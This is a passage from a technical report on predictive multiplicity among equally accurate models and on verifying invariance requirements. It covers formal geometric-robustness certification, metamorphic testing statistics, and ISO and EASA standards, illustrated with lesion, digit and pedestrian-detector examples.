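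*Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2025) found that the choice of threshold can reverse the relationship between class overlap and multiplicity. Earlier studies had reported more multiplicity in tasks whose classes overlap more, but they set a separate threshold for each task. The paper instead holds the threshold fixed and compares training sets for a single task that differ in one example. If all the good models have a higher loss on the first set's example than on the second's, the Rashomon set for the first is a subset of the Rashomon set for the second. More overlap then means less multiplicity. For training sets that differ in several examples, this is a conjecture, which the paper's experiments support. Replacing an easy example with a mislabelled one also shrinks the Rashomon set, by pushing models over the threshold, but it adds no knowledge about the task.

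A constraint can raise average disagreement even when the threshold is fixed. Suppose that nine models in a set of ten approve an applicant and one refuses. Two models drawn at random disagree 20% of the time. If a constraint removes five of the models that approve, the figure rises to 40%, although the constraint adds no models. The average also depends on how the models are weighted, and a training algorithm returns some of them far more often than others. It can still be the more relevant measure for estimating how likely a retrained model is to reverse a decision.

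### Finding the models

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) sorts the methods for exploring Rashomon sets into three kinds: listing every model, sampling some, and searching for models with a particular property.

Complete lists are feasible for simple classes such as small decision trees, where an algorithm can prove that whole branches of the search contain no good model and skip them. For ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, no list is necessary. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) gives the known formula for the set. With X as the table of training inputs and w\* as the best weights, it is the ellipsoid

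$$(w-w^*)^{\top}(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)(w-w^*)\le\varepsilon$$

The ellipsoid is long in directions where the training inputs vary little. For example, with 100 pairs of identical sensor readings with a mean square of 1, and λ = 1, the range of predictions is about 14 times as wide at (1, −1) as at (1, 1).

Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers usually sample models by retraining with new random seeds, as in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and discard any that miss the threshold. According to Hsu and Calmon, Breiman retrained a small network 100 times this way and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

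Retraining can also miss most of the variation among acceptable models. When gradient descent fits the sensor model, it changes both weights by the same amount at every step because the two readings are equal, so the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, every run predicts a value between −0.2 and 0.2 at (1, −1), while the predictions of acceptable models range from −3 to 3. Every run also ends with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so forbidding negative weights would appear to make no difference, even though it cuts the range of acceptable predictions there by two thirds.

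Dropout sampling avoids retraining by altering one trained network. It randomly switches off some of the network's units or multiplies its weights by random noise, and keeps the altered network if its loss stays within the tolerance. The dropout paper reports that this was 20 to 5,000 times faster than retraining and other baselines. For ridge regression, the expected rise in loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of switching off a weight, so raising p from 1% to 10% makes the expected rise about nine times as large. Low rates keep most altered networks in the Rashomon set, but they also keep them close to the original network, so the method may miss a very different solution.

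Adversarial weight perturbation searches directly for extreme models. It adjusts a trained network's weights to push its score for one input towards each category in turn, and stops at the loss threshold. Hsu and Calmon prove that at most c models, where c is the number of categories, are enough to determine the Rashomon capacity at an input. A good search therefore needs only a few models per input, but it has to start again for every input.

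With any method, an incomplete search gives only a lower bound on the largest disagreement, because it finds only some of the models that exist. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measured the shortfall for small decision trees. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, 500 sampled trees gave an ambiguity of 0.48, and the complete set of more than two million gave 0.52. The small gap is encouraging for trees, but nobody can run the same check on large networks, because the complete set is unknown.

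The dropout paper states that any estimate from a sample of models is too low, which is true for maxima but not for every measure. Frohnapfel and colleagues also counted the people for whom more than a given share of the models disagreed with the majority. The sample overestimated this count on two of the three data sets and tended to underestimate it on the third.

The difference between two lower bounds does not bound the true difference, which makes it hard to compare lower bounds from before and after a constraint. If the observed range falls from 6 to 2, the constraint may have removed models, or the second search may have been worse. A developer can reduce the problem by putting the same effort into both searches and by adding every constrained model found to the unconstrained set, since it is also acceptable without the constraint. In the sensor example, ten ordinary runs and the one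 model that ignores x₂ would together show a range of at least 0.8, which is more than the ten runs showed alone.

### Evidence on constraints and data choices

Singh and Castillo searched for models under a monotonicity constraint. They studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build simple scoring systems, which give each inmate points for 43 features. Every feature was coded so that a higher value meant more risk, and none could have negative points. Progress in rehabilitation could therefore never raise the score. The search also favoured models with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

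It returned 78 models with similar training performance, but their points for particular features varied considerably. On inmates released in 2019, two models chosen at random still made the same prediction 91% of the time, so average disagreement was 9%. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the inmates, so ambiguity was about 30%.

Such agreement is well above the minimum possible. If r of k models misjudge a person, r(k − r) pairs of models disagree about that person, so total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. Singh and Castillo use this to derive a lower bound on average agreement, which is about 57% for 78 models that are each wrong about 30% of people. The models in the study agreed much more than this, so they must have made many of the same mistakes.

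They suggest that monotonicity and the similar error rates may have contributed to the lower disagreement, since earlier studies that found more disagreement had restricted models by loss alone. But those studies also used different data. Testing the explanation would require a second search for models on the same prison records, with the same loss threshold but with negative points allowed.

According to *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026), Long and colleagues showed in 2023 that fairness constraints between groups can make decisions about individuals more arbitrary. This doesn't contradict the subset argument because, according to the dropout paper, they measured multiplicity by the standard deviation of the scores, which can rise even when the set shrinks.

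In *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, Cavus and Biecek (2024) tested two common ways of preparing data on 21 data sets in which one class was much rarer than the other. Balancing, one of the two, evens out the classes, for example by duplicating rare cases or generating artificial ones. All ten balancing methods raised discrepancy and also obscurity, which is the average share of models that contradict the reference model.

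Filtering removes input variables that have no statistically significant relation to the label. It imposes an exact invariance, because a model can't depend on a variable it never receives. Cavus and Biecek conclude from their plots that filtering plays a critical role in reducing multiplicity, but their main statistical test found no significant difference in obscurity (p = 0.78) or discrepancy (p = 0.88). A second test, which accounted for the balancing method, did find a difference in obscurity, which they interpret as an increase.

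Neither result shows how much the underlying sets grew or shrank. Cavus and Biecek set the threshold at 0.05 from the best model in each set, so it changed whenever the data changed. Their software also trained only a small number of models for each set.

Data choices can affect multiplicity even under a fixed threshold. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi found that, when predicting people's incomes, changing how gaps in the records were filled moved multiplicity from 14% to 24%. Frohnapfel and colleagues predicted whether people were employed, also with a fixed threshold, and compared decision trees trained on one fixed sample with trees trained on resampled or slightly altered versions of it. Varying the data uncovered more conflicting predictions than varying only the seed and the trees' settings. They set a tolerance of ten percentage points of accuracy, which was wide enough to include models that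 few developers would deploy.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons", and Frohnapfel and colleagues propose the share of models that give a conflicting prediction as one way to do so. They add that a conflict in the sample proves that a person's result depends on the choice of model, but finding none does not prove that the result is independent of that choice.

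### Training deliberately different models

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) comes closest to measuring disagreement off-distribution. It defines the degree of underspecification as the share of the model class's volume occupied by the largest group of models that all have low training and validation loss but whose predictions all differ from one another on almost every off-distribution input. Taken literally, this definition allows only two models in the group when there are two possible labels, because at least two of any three models must agree on each input. The paper's training method uses a more workable condition.

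It trains several networks together and adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. The first compares the networks' input gradients. A network's gradient at an input is the direction of change that raises its score fastest, and the penalty for a pair of networks f and g is

$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f(x),\,\nabla_x g(x)\big)$$

This is zero if the gradients are perpendicular, meaning that the networks respond to different changes in the input. In the sensor example, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). The models that use only x₁ and only x₂ both fit the data, and their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular.

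Perpendicular gradients are too easy to obtain with images, because two networks could differ only in how they respond to patterns of isolated pixels that no photograph contains, and still agree on every real picture. The second penalty therefore measures how far each gradient departs from the directions in which natural images vary. The method learns these directions from unlabelled images, ideally similar to those the model will see in use.

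The choice of unlabelled images can determine the result. If the unlabelled sensor readings were also always equal, the only natural direction would be (1, 1), and the second penalty would push every model towards weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The search would miss the disagreement at (1, −1).

Teney and colleagues applied the method to tissue slides from different hospitals, questions about photographs and collages of small images. In one example, three networks gave the same answers on most training and validation questions while relying on different objects in the pictures. The method also found predictive features that ERM had missed, and combining a selection of them produced a model that performed better off-distribution. The selection needed outside information, such as labelled off-distribution examples or an expert's judgement, because validation scores could not be used to identify the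 better models.

The number of networks that can be trained in this way has been used as an indicator of underspecification. A high number is easy to interpret, since each additional network is a concrete alternative. A low number could mean that there is little underspecification, but it could also mean that the penalties were too strong or that training failed.

### The missing comparison for invariances

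Nobody appears to have published the full comparison for an invariance, which would use a fixed loss threshold, a serious search for extremes both with and without the invariance, and off-distribution inputs. Research on predictive multiplicity mostly uses inputs from the training distribution, and Ganesh and colleagues list off-distribution robustness among the little-studied forms of multiplicity. Teney and colleagues use off-distribution inputs, but they search for diverse models and do not test how many a stated invariance would exclude.

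Liu and O'Gorman's comparison of random seeds in a warmer climate is a partial substitute, but they measured the spread in accuracy rather than the disagreement between predictions.

Guarantees for symmetric architectures cover how one network answers rotated copies of the same photograph, but not whether two networks agree on a single photograph. To measure disagreement between networks, a developer of lesion classifiers could collect unlabelled photographs from a new clinic and search for the two ordinary networks that disagree on the most photographs, then repeat the search among rotation-invariant networks with the same held-out loss. If the worst pair disagreed on 40% of the photographs in both searches, the developer would have found no evidence that rotation invariance narrowed the choice of model for that clinic, even if every network in the second search handled rotation perfectly.

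## Turning a stated invariance into a verifiable requirement

A hospital that buys a lesion classifier gets one model from the Rashomon set and needs to know whether that model meets the written requirements. How confidently the developer can answer depends on exactly what is required.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis is the same after any quarter turn | Proof from the architecture | Every input, apart from rounding and programming errors |
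| This photograph keeps its diagnosis at every angle up to 5° | Formal verification | That photograph, at all angles in the range |
| At most 0.1% of photographs change diagnosis when rotated | Statistical testing | The population and the transformations sampled |
| The model will be as consistent in clinics that join next year | An assumption, checked by monitoring | Nothing until data from those clinics arrive |

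The proof of invariance for a symmetric architecture applies to the design, so the developer still has to check that the program implements it correctly. Running a few photographs at all four angles and comparing the outputs will expose most programming errors, but the other claims take more work to verify.

### Enclosing every rotated version of a photograph

Testing a network on a photograph rotated by 5° and 6° doesn't show what happens at 5.37°. Formal verification covers the whole range of angles. It encloses all the rotated versions of the photograph in a set simple enough to analyze algebraically, then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for everything in the set.

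Each pixel of a rotated image gets its value from a point in the original, usually by interpolation between the four nearest pixels. As the angle θ increases, the pixel's value p(θ) follows an irregular curve. DeepG, a method from 2019, encloses the curve between two straight lines:

$$a\,\theta+b\ \le\ p(\theta)\ \le\ a'\theta+b'$$

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain how it finds the lines and present a faster version, Super-DeepG. For the lower line, the procedure is as follows:

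1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles, and fit a line that lies as close as possible to these values without rising above any of them.
2. Calculate a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change per degree.
3. Divide the range into small steps of width w and compute the gap at the middle of each. Between these points the gap can shrink by at most Lw/2, so lowering the line by enough to cover that keeps it below the whole curve. If L is 0.4 per degree and w is 0.1°, the allowance is 0.02.

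The upper line works the same way. The verifier then carries the bounds for all pixels through the network, layer by layer, and calculates the smallest lead the correct category can have over any other. If that lead is positive, the network's answer cannot change anywhere in the range.

Bounds that vary with the angle can make a proof succeed where fixed bounds fail. Suppose two pixels, p₁ and p₂, both equal the angle θ as it runs from 0 to 1, and the correct category leads by 0.1 + p₁ − p₂, which is always 0.1. Bounds that only limit each pixel to between 0 and 1 also allow p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, where the lead is −0.9, so the proof fails. If linear bounds keep both pixels within 0.02 of θ, the smallest lead is 0.06 and the proof succeeds. Fixed bounds also work if the range is split into 20 equal intervals, but this takes 20 proofs instead of one. Within each interval the pixels can differ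 by at most 0.05, so the lead is at least 0.05.

Shifts need the same treatment as rotations, with two parameters instead of one. Brightness is easier because adding the same amount to every pixel is already a linear change, so the lines fit exactly as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that constraints are straightforward to write for simple changes of pixel intensity but not for geometric ones.

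### What a missing certificate means

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), lists three possible results of formal verification: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. With transformed images, a counterexample still needs checking, because the enclosure around the rotated images also contains images that no rotation can produce. To confirm a fault, the developer has to rotate the original photograph by the suspected angle and run the network on the result.

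An image without a certificate may therefore be one that the model handles well. Cohen and colleagues report results for a network that recognises handwritten digits, using 100 test images and rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. PWL replaces each straight line with several connected line segments.

| Method | Width of each interval | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% |
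| PWL | 6° | 91% |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% |

The network classified 98% of the unrotated images correctly, so no method could certify more than that. With narrow intervals, every digit it recognised upright was certified for the full 60-degree range. The 12 extra certificates came entirely from a tighter enclosure. A requirement such as "at least 90% of test images certified" should therefore specify the verifier and its settings. Otherwise, the developer may retrain a model when finer intervals would have been enough.

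Progress has mostly consisted of making tight enclosures affordable. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), which introduced PWL, calls geometric changes an intrinsically much harder problem than changes limited by pixel distance. DeepG took about 40 minutes per image to verify rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, and Super-DeepG took between two and eight seconds. Both certified 65% of images, on a network with 74% accuracy. (DeepG ran on ordinary processors and Super-DeepG on a graphics card, so the algorithm does not deserve all the credit.)

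Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, had already built a verifier fast enough to use during training, and they were the first to train networks for such certificates. Their verifier relies on cruder enclosures and very narrow intervals. On networks trained for it, the verifier does about as well as Super-DeepG, but on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network it never exceeded 23%.

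These are small images and, by current standards, small networks. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking about four seconds per image. Cohen and colleagues report that DeepG and PWL do not scale that far.

Randomized smoothing, an older alternative, classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the majority answer. Its certificate applies to that majority vote, not to a single run of the network, and normally holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty. Most of this work also covers only one transformation, or a fixed combination of transformations, applied to the whole image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends verification to several transformations that affect different objects in the same view.

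### When the camera moves

When a car's camera views a traffic sign from a different position, the perspective changes, which is not the same as rotating the sign in the plane of the picture. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derived the exact formula for how this change affects flat objects such as signs, road markings and runways, and used it to calculate the enclosures.

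The share of images they could certify falls quickly as the range of camera motion grows. For a camera that turns sideways by up to 1 degree, they certified 76% of handwritten digits. This fell to 57% for up to 3 degrees, 25% for up to 5 degrees and zero for up to 10 degrees. They certified no images on a traffic-sign benchmark, where a verification took 89 minutes on average and 178 runs timed out. They also tested a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible and that had no special training for robustness. They could certify 16% of its test images for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

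Durand and colleagues take these numbers as signs of real weakness in the networks. That is plausible, but the numbers are only lower limits. Their experiments did not split the range into many intervals and verify each one separately. Splitting made a large difference for the digits above, and Durand and colleagues name it as the usual remedy for large ranges.

The certificate also depends on how the software simulates the movement. When a real camera turns, it records parts of the scene that were outside the original picture, but the software has to fill them in, for example with black pixels or a reflection of the picture. For sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images with black filling and 42% with reflection.

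### From certified images to all images

A certificate for a test image holds only for that image. ISO/IEC 24029-2 illustrates this with an image of a car that is still classified as a car when rotated by up to 5 degrees. If the test images are a random sample, the share that is certified can be used to estimate the share in the population. For example, if 98 of 100 test images have a certificate, then with 95% confidence at most about 6% of the images in the population would lack one.

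An invariance requirement over a limited range of rotations makes sense only for a limited set of inputs, such as digits that people wrote roughly upright. Suppose a digit classifier had to keep its answer whenever any image was turned by 5 degrees. Starting from a 6, 36 such turns produce a 9, and the answer could not change at any of them, so the classifier would have to give both digits the same label. Nobody has a formula that separates roughly upright handwritten digits from all other images.

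Other properties suit a check over every input. The rule that predicted risk never falls as the dose rises is one of them, because a doctor can state the valid range of each input, for example doses from 0 to 10 and ages from 18 to 100. The verifier then looks for the worst violation in the whole region:

$$\max_{z,\;d\le d'}\ f(d,z)-f(d',z)$$

Here d and d′ are two doses and z stands for the patient's other characteristics. If the maximum is zero, the network is monotone for every patient in the region, including patients unlike any in the data.

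A verifier can find violations that tests miss. Suppose a network computes f(d) = max(0, d) − 1.5 max(0, d − 8), where d is the dose. The predicted risk rises up to a dose of 8 and then falls, from 8 to 7 at a dose of 10. If no test patient received more than 7, every test passes, but the verifier finds the doses 8 and 10 as a counterexample. ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives collision avoidance in air traffic as a field where such global properties are practical, since each input, unlike a single pixel, has a meaning and a known range. For networks with many inputs, the search can also take too long, in which case a monotone architecture is the simpler solution.

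### Metamorphic testing and its arithmetic

Testers have to check most requirements for large models by sampling. They can use metamorphic testing for this if they draw inputs at random from the population the requirement covers and transformations from the stated range, then count the violations. The method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works for a network of any size.

If the true violation rate is δ, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the δ at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

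$$\delta_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 trials without a violation, the limit is 0.1%. A single violation raises it to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

The limit applies only to the sampled population as a whole, and the failure rate may be far higher in parts of it. If rare road signs make up 1% of the 3,000 trials, only 30 trials involve them, and the limit for rare signs alone is 9.5%. The limit also assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand frames from 30 drives may contain little more information than 30 trials, because neighbouring frames show the same street in the same light.

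Testing models until one passes also invalidates the 95% confidence level. Suppose a team trains 20 models from different random seeds, each with a true violation rate of exactly 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a violation. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the team will choose that one. Testing the chosen model on fresh data would restore the guarantee. A test result also applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to the pipeline that produced it. Retraining produces a different member of the Rashomon set, even with the same data and settings, so the developer has to test again.

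Metamorphic tests find real faults. CheckList exposed new bugs in a commercial sentiment model. Azulay and Weiss effectively ran a metamorphic test when they shifted images by one pixel, and this exposed a fault in widely used image classifiers.

Testing 3,000 photographs at one random angle each could easily miss a failure that occurs only between 4.10° and 4.11°. Formal verification rules out such a failure, but only for the photographs it certifies. A low average failure rate is not enough when a failure at a rare angle would be serious or when an attacker could choose the angle.

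### Why augmentation is not proof

Developers sometimes offer their augmentation as evidence of invariance, as in "we trained with rotations of up to 15 degrees". Augmentation makes invariance more likely, but it does not distinguish between the models that the same training could have produced. Gerken and Kessel's individual magnet networks, for example, lost much of their invariance on unfamiliar grids despite full augmentation.

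Testing with the same transformations that training used is better, provided the photographs are new. If the requirement concerns software rotations of up to 15 degrees, this is the right test. A good result is weaker evidence about leaning signs or real fog, because training has reduced the model's errors on this particular simulation, including its artificial borders and type of blur, and the improvement may not carry over. For instance, most of Patch Gaussian's gain disappeared on corruptions unlike the augmentation. A failure is still informative, because a model that cannot handle the transformations it trained on is unlikely to handle others.

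### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 uses "stability" to mean the extent to which an output stays the same when the input changes. Under its central clause, a stability criterion establishes whether the property holds "within a specific domain, not just for a specific set of examples". The criterion must define the domain, the possible outputs and the expected property. A developer who certifies a network on 100 photographs has, in this sense, checked 100 very small domains. The standard explains how to use formal methods but does not specify how much change a network must withstand.

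A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), numbered 24029-3, covers statistical methods. It was still a draft for comment in December 2025. Its approach is close to the kind of requirement described in this report's section on domain knowledge. Developers would have to describe the expected perturbations at the outset, including their variability and intensity, and justify the description. They would set thresholds before the assessment, test each perturbation separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations. Test data should be independent of the training data as far as is practical. The draft lists metamorphic testing as a method and, like the earlier standard, lets the developer choose the threshold.

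One of its decision rules is too lenient. A system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, and the clause requires no allowance for sampling error. With a threshold of 0.1%, a developer could run 100 trials, observe no failures and pass, although the true failure rate might be as high as 3%. Requiring the upper confidence limit for the failure rate to be below the threshold would fix this.

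ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. Its scope covers properties of AI systems that developers can use to construct "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". An invariance would be one piece of such an argument. The document has separate clauses on deriving safety requirements, designing thresholds, testing the AI component and taking measures during operation. ISO 21448 (2022) addresses the related problem of hazards that arise when a function works as designed but handles a situation badly, such as low sun in the camera.

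Aviation's rules are less settled. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to a notice from the Czech aviation authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the requirements would depend on how much authority an AI system has and how much it affects safety.

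Until such rules apply, EASA's concept papers guide the approval of machine-learning applications. They set out a "learning assurance" process for training and checking a model. EASA acknowledges that several areas still need research to identify "efficient and practicable means of compliance". The runway classifier above illustrates the difficulty, since the available verifier could certify very few of its images.

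### The fog requirement, from test plan to decision

The requirement for the pedestrian detector allowed nine consecutive bad frames in at most 1 of 10,000 daylight approaches in simulated fog with visibility of 100 metres or more. The fog formula has one parameter, density, so a verifier could in principle enclose the foggy versions of a picture as it does the rotated ones. But Cohen and colleagues have yet to extend their method to object detection, so the manufacturer has to rely on testing.

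With no violations, 30,000 independent approaches would be enough, but a single violation would fail that test. The manufacturer therefore chooses 50,000 approaches and decides in advance to accept at most one violation, for which the upper limit is 0.95 in 10,000. A detector with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 will pass this test 91% of the time, but one with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, will pass only 29% of the time. A developer therefore has to aim well below the permitted rate or run a larger test.

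Each approach involves a different pedestrian, and the drives come from many cities and were not used in training. Suppose the test produces one violation, in the densest tenth of the fog levels. The detector passes under the rule, but only 5,000 approaches had fog that dense, and the upper limit on the violation rate for them alone is 9.5 in 10,000. The manufacturer would need new data to exclude the densest fog and claim no violations in the remaining 45,000 approaches, because it would have chosen the cut after seeing the result. A better decision is to accept the requirement as written, report the result for dense fog separately, and commission 30,000 more approaches in dense fog before relying on the detector in regions where such fog is common.

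All of this concerns simulated fog, so the manufacturer checks the simulation by filming dummies on a test track in clear air and again in real fog. If 300 approaches produce no violations, the violation rate in that fog is below 1% with 95% confidence. This test would expose a badly wrong formula, but its 1% bound is a hundred times too high to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000. The manufacturer accepts the detector on the assumption that the formula is accurate enough, and records this assumption along with the others.

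| Assumption | What to monitor |
|---|---|
| Real fog affects the detector much as the formula does | Missed pedestrians in recordings from foggy drives |
| The car notices when visibility drops below 100 m | Its estimates against readings from weather stations |
| Pedestrians and streets resemble those in the test | Clothing, lighting and road types in newly served cities |
| The tracker still needs nine misses to lose an object | Every change to the tracker's software |
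| The detector is the model that passed | Retraining, new chips or lower numerical precision |

The ISO/IEC draft includes much of this. Developers would regularly collect representative data in operation and apply the same thresholds as before deployment, doing both more often where the risk is higher. They would also check the effect of a change in arithmetic, since a network that runs with less precise numbers in the car may not give the same outputs as in the laboratory.

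Monitoring cannot make up for a lack of variety in the test. If a medical model met its requirement in all five hospitals where it was tested, the formula above, with hospitals as the trials, gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of hospitals where it would fail. This limit assumes that the five are a random sample of the hospitals that will use the model, but they are usually the ones that agreed to share data.
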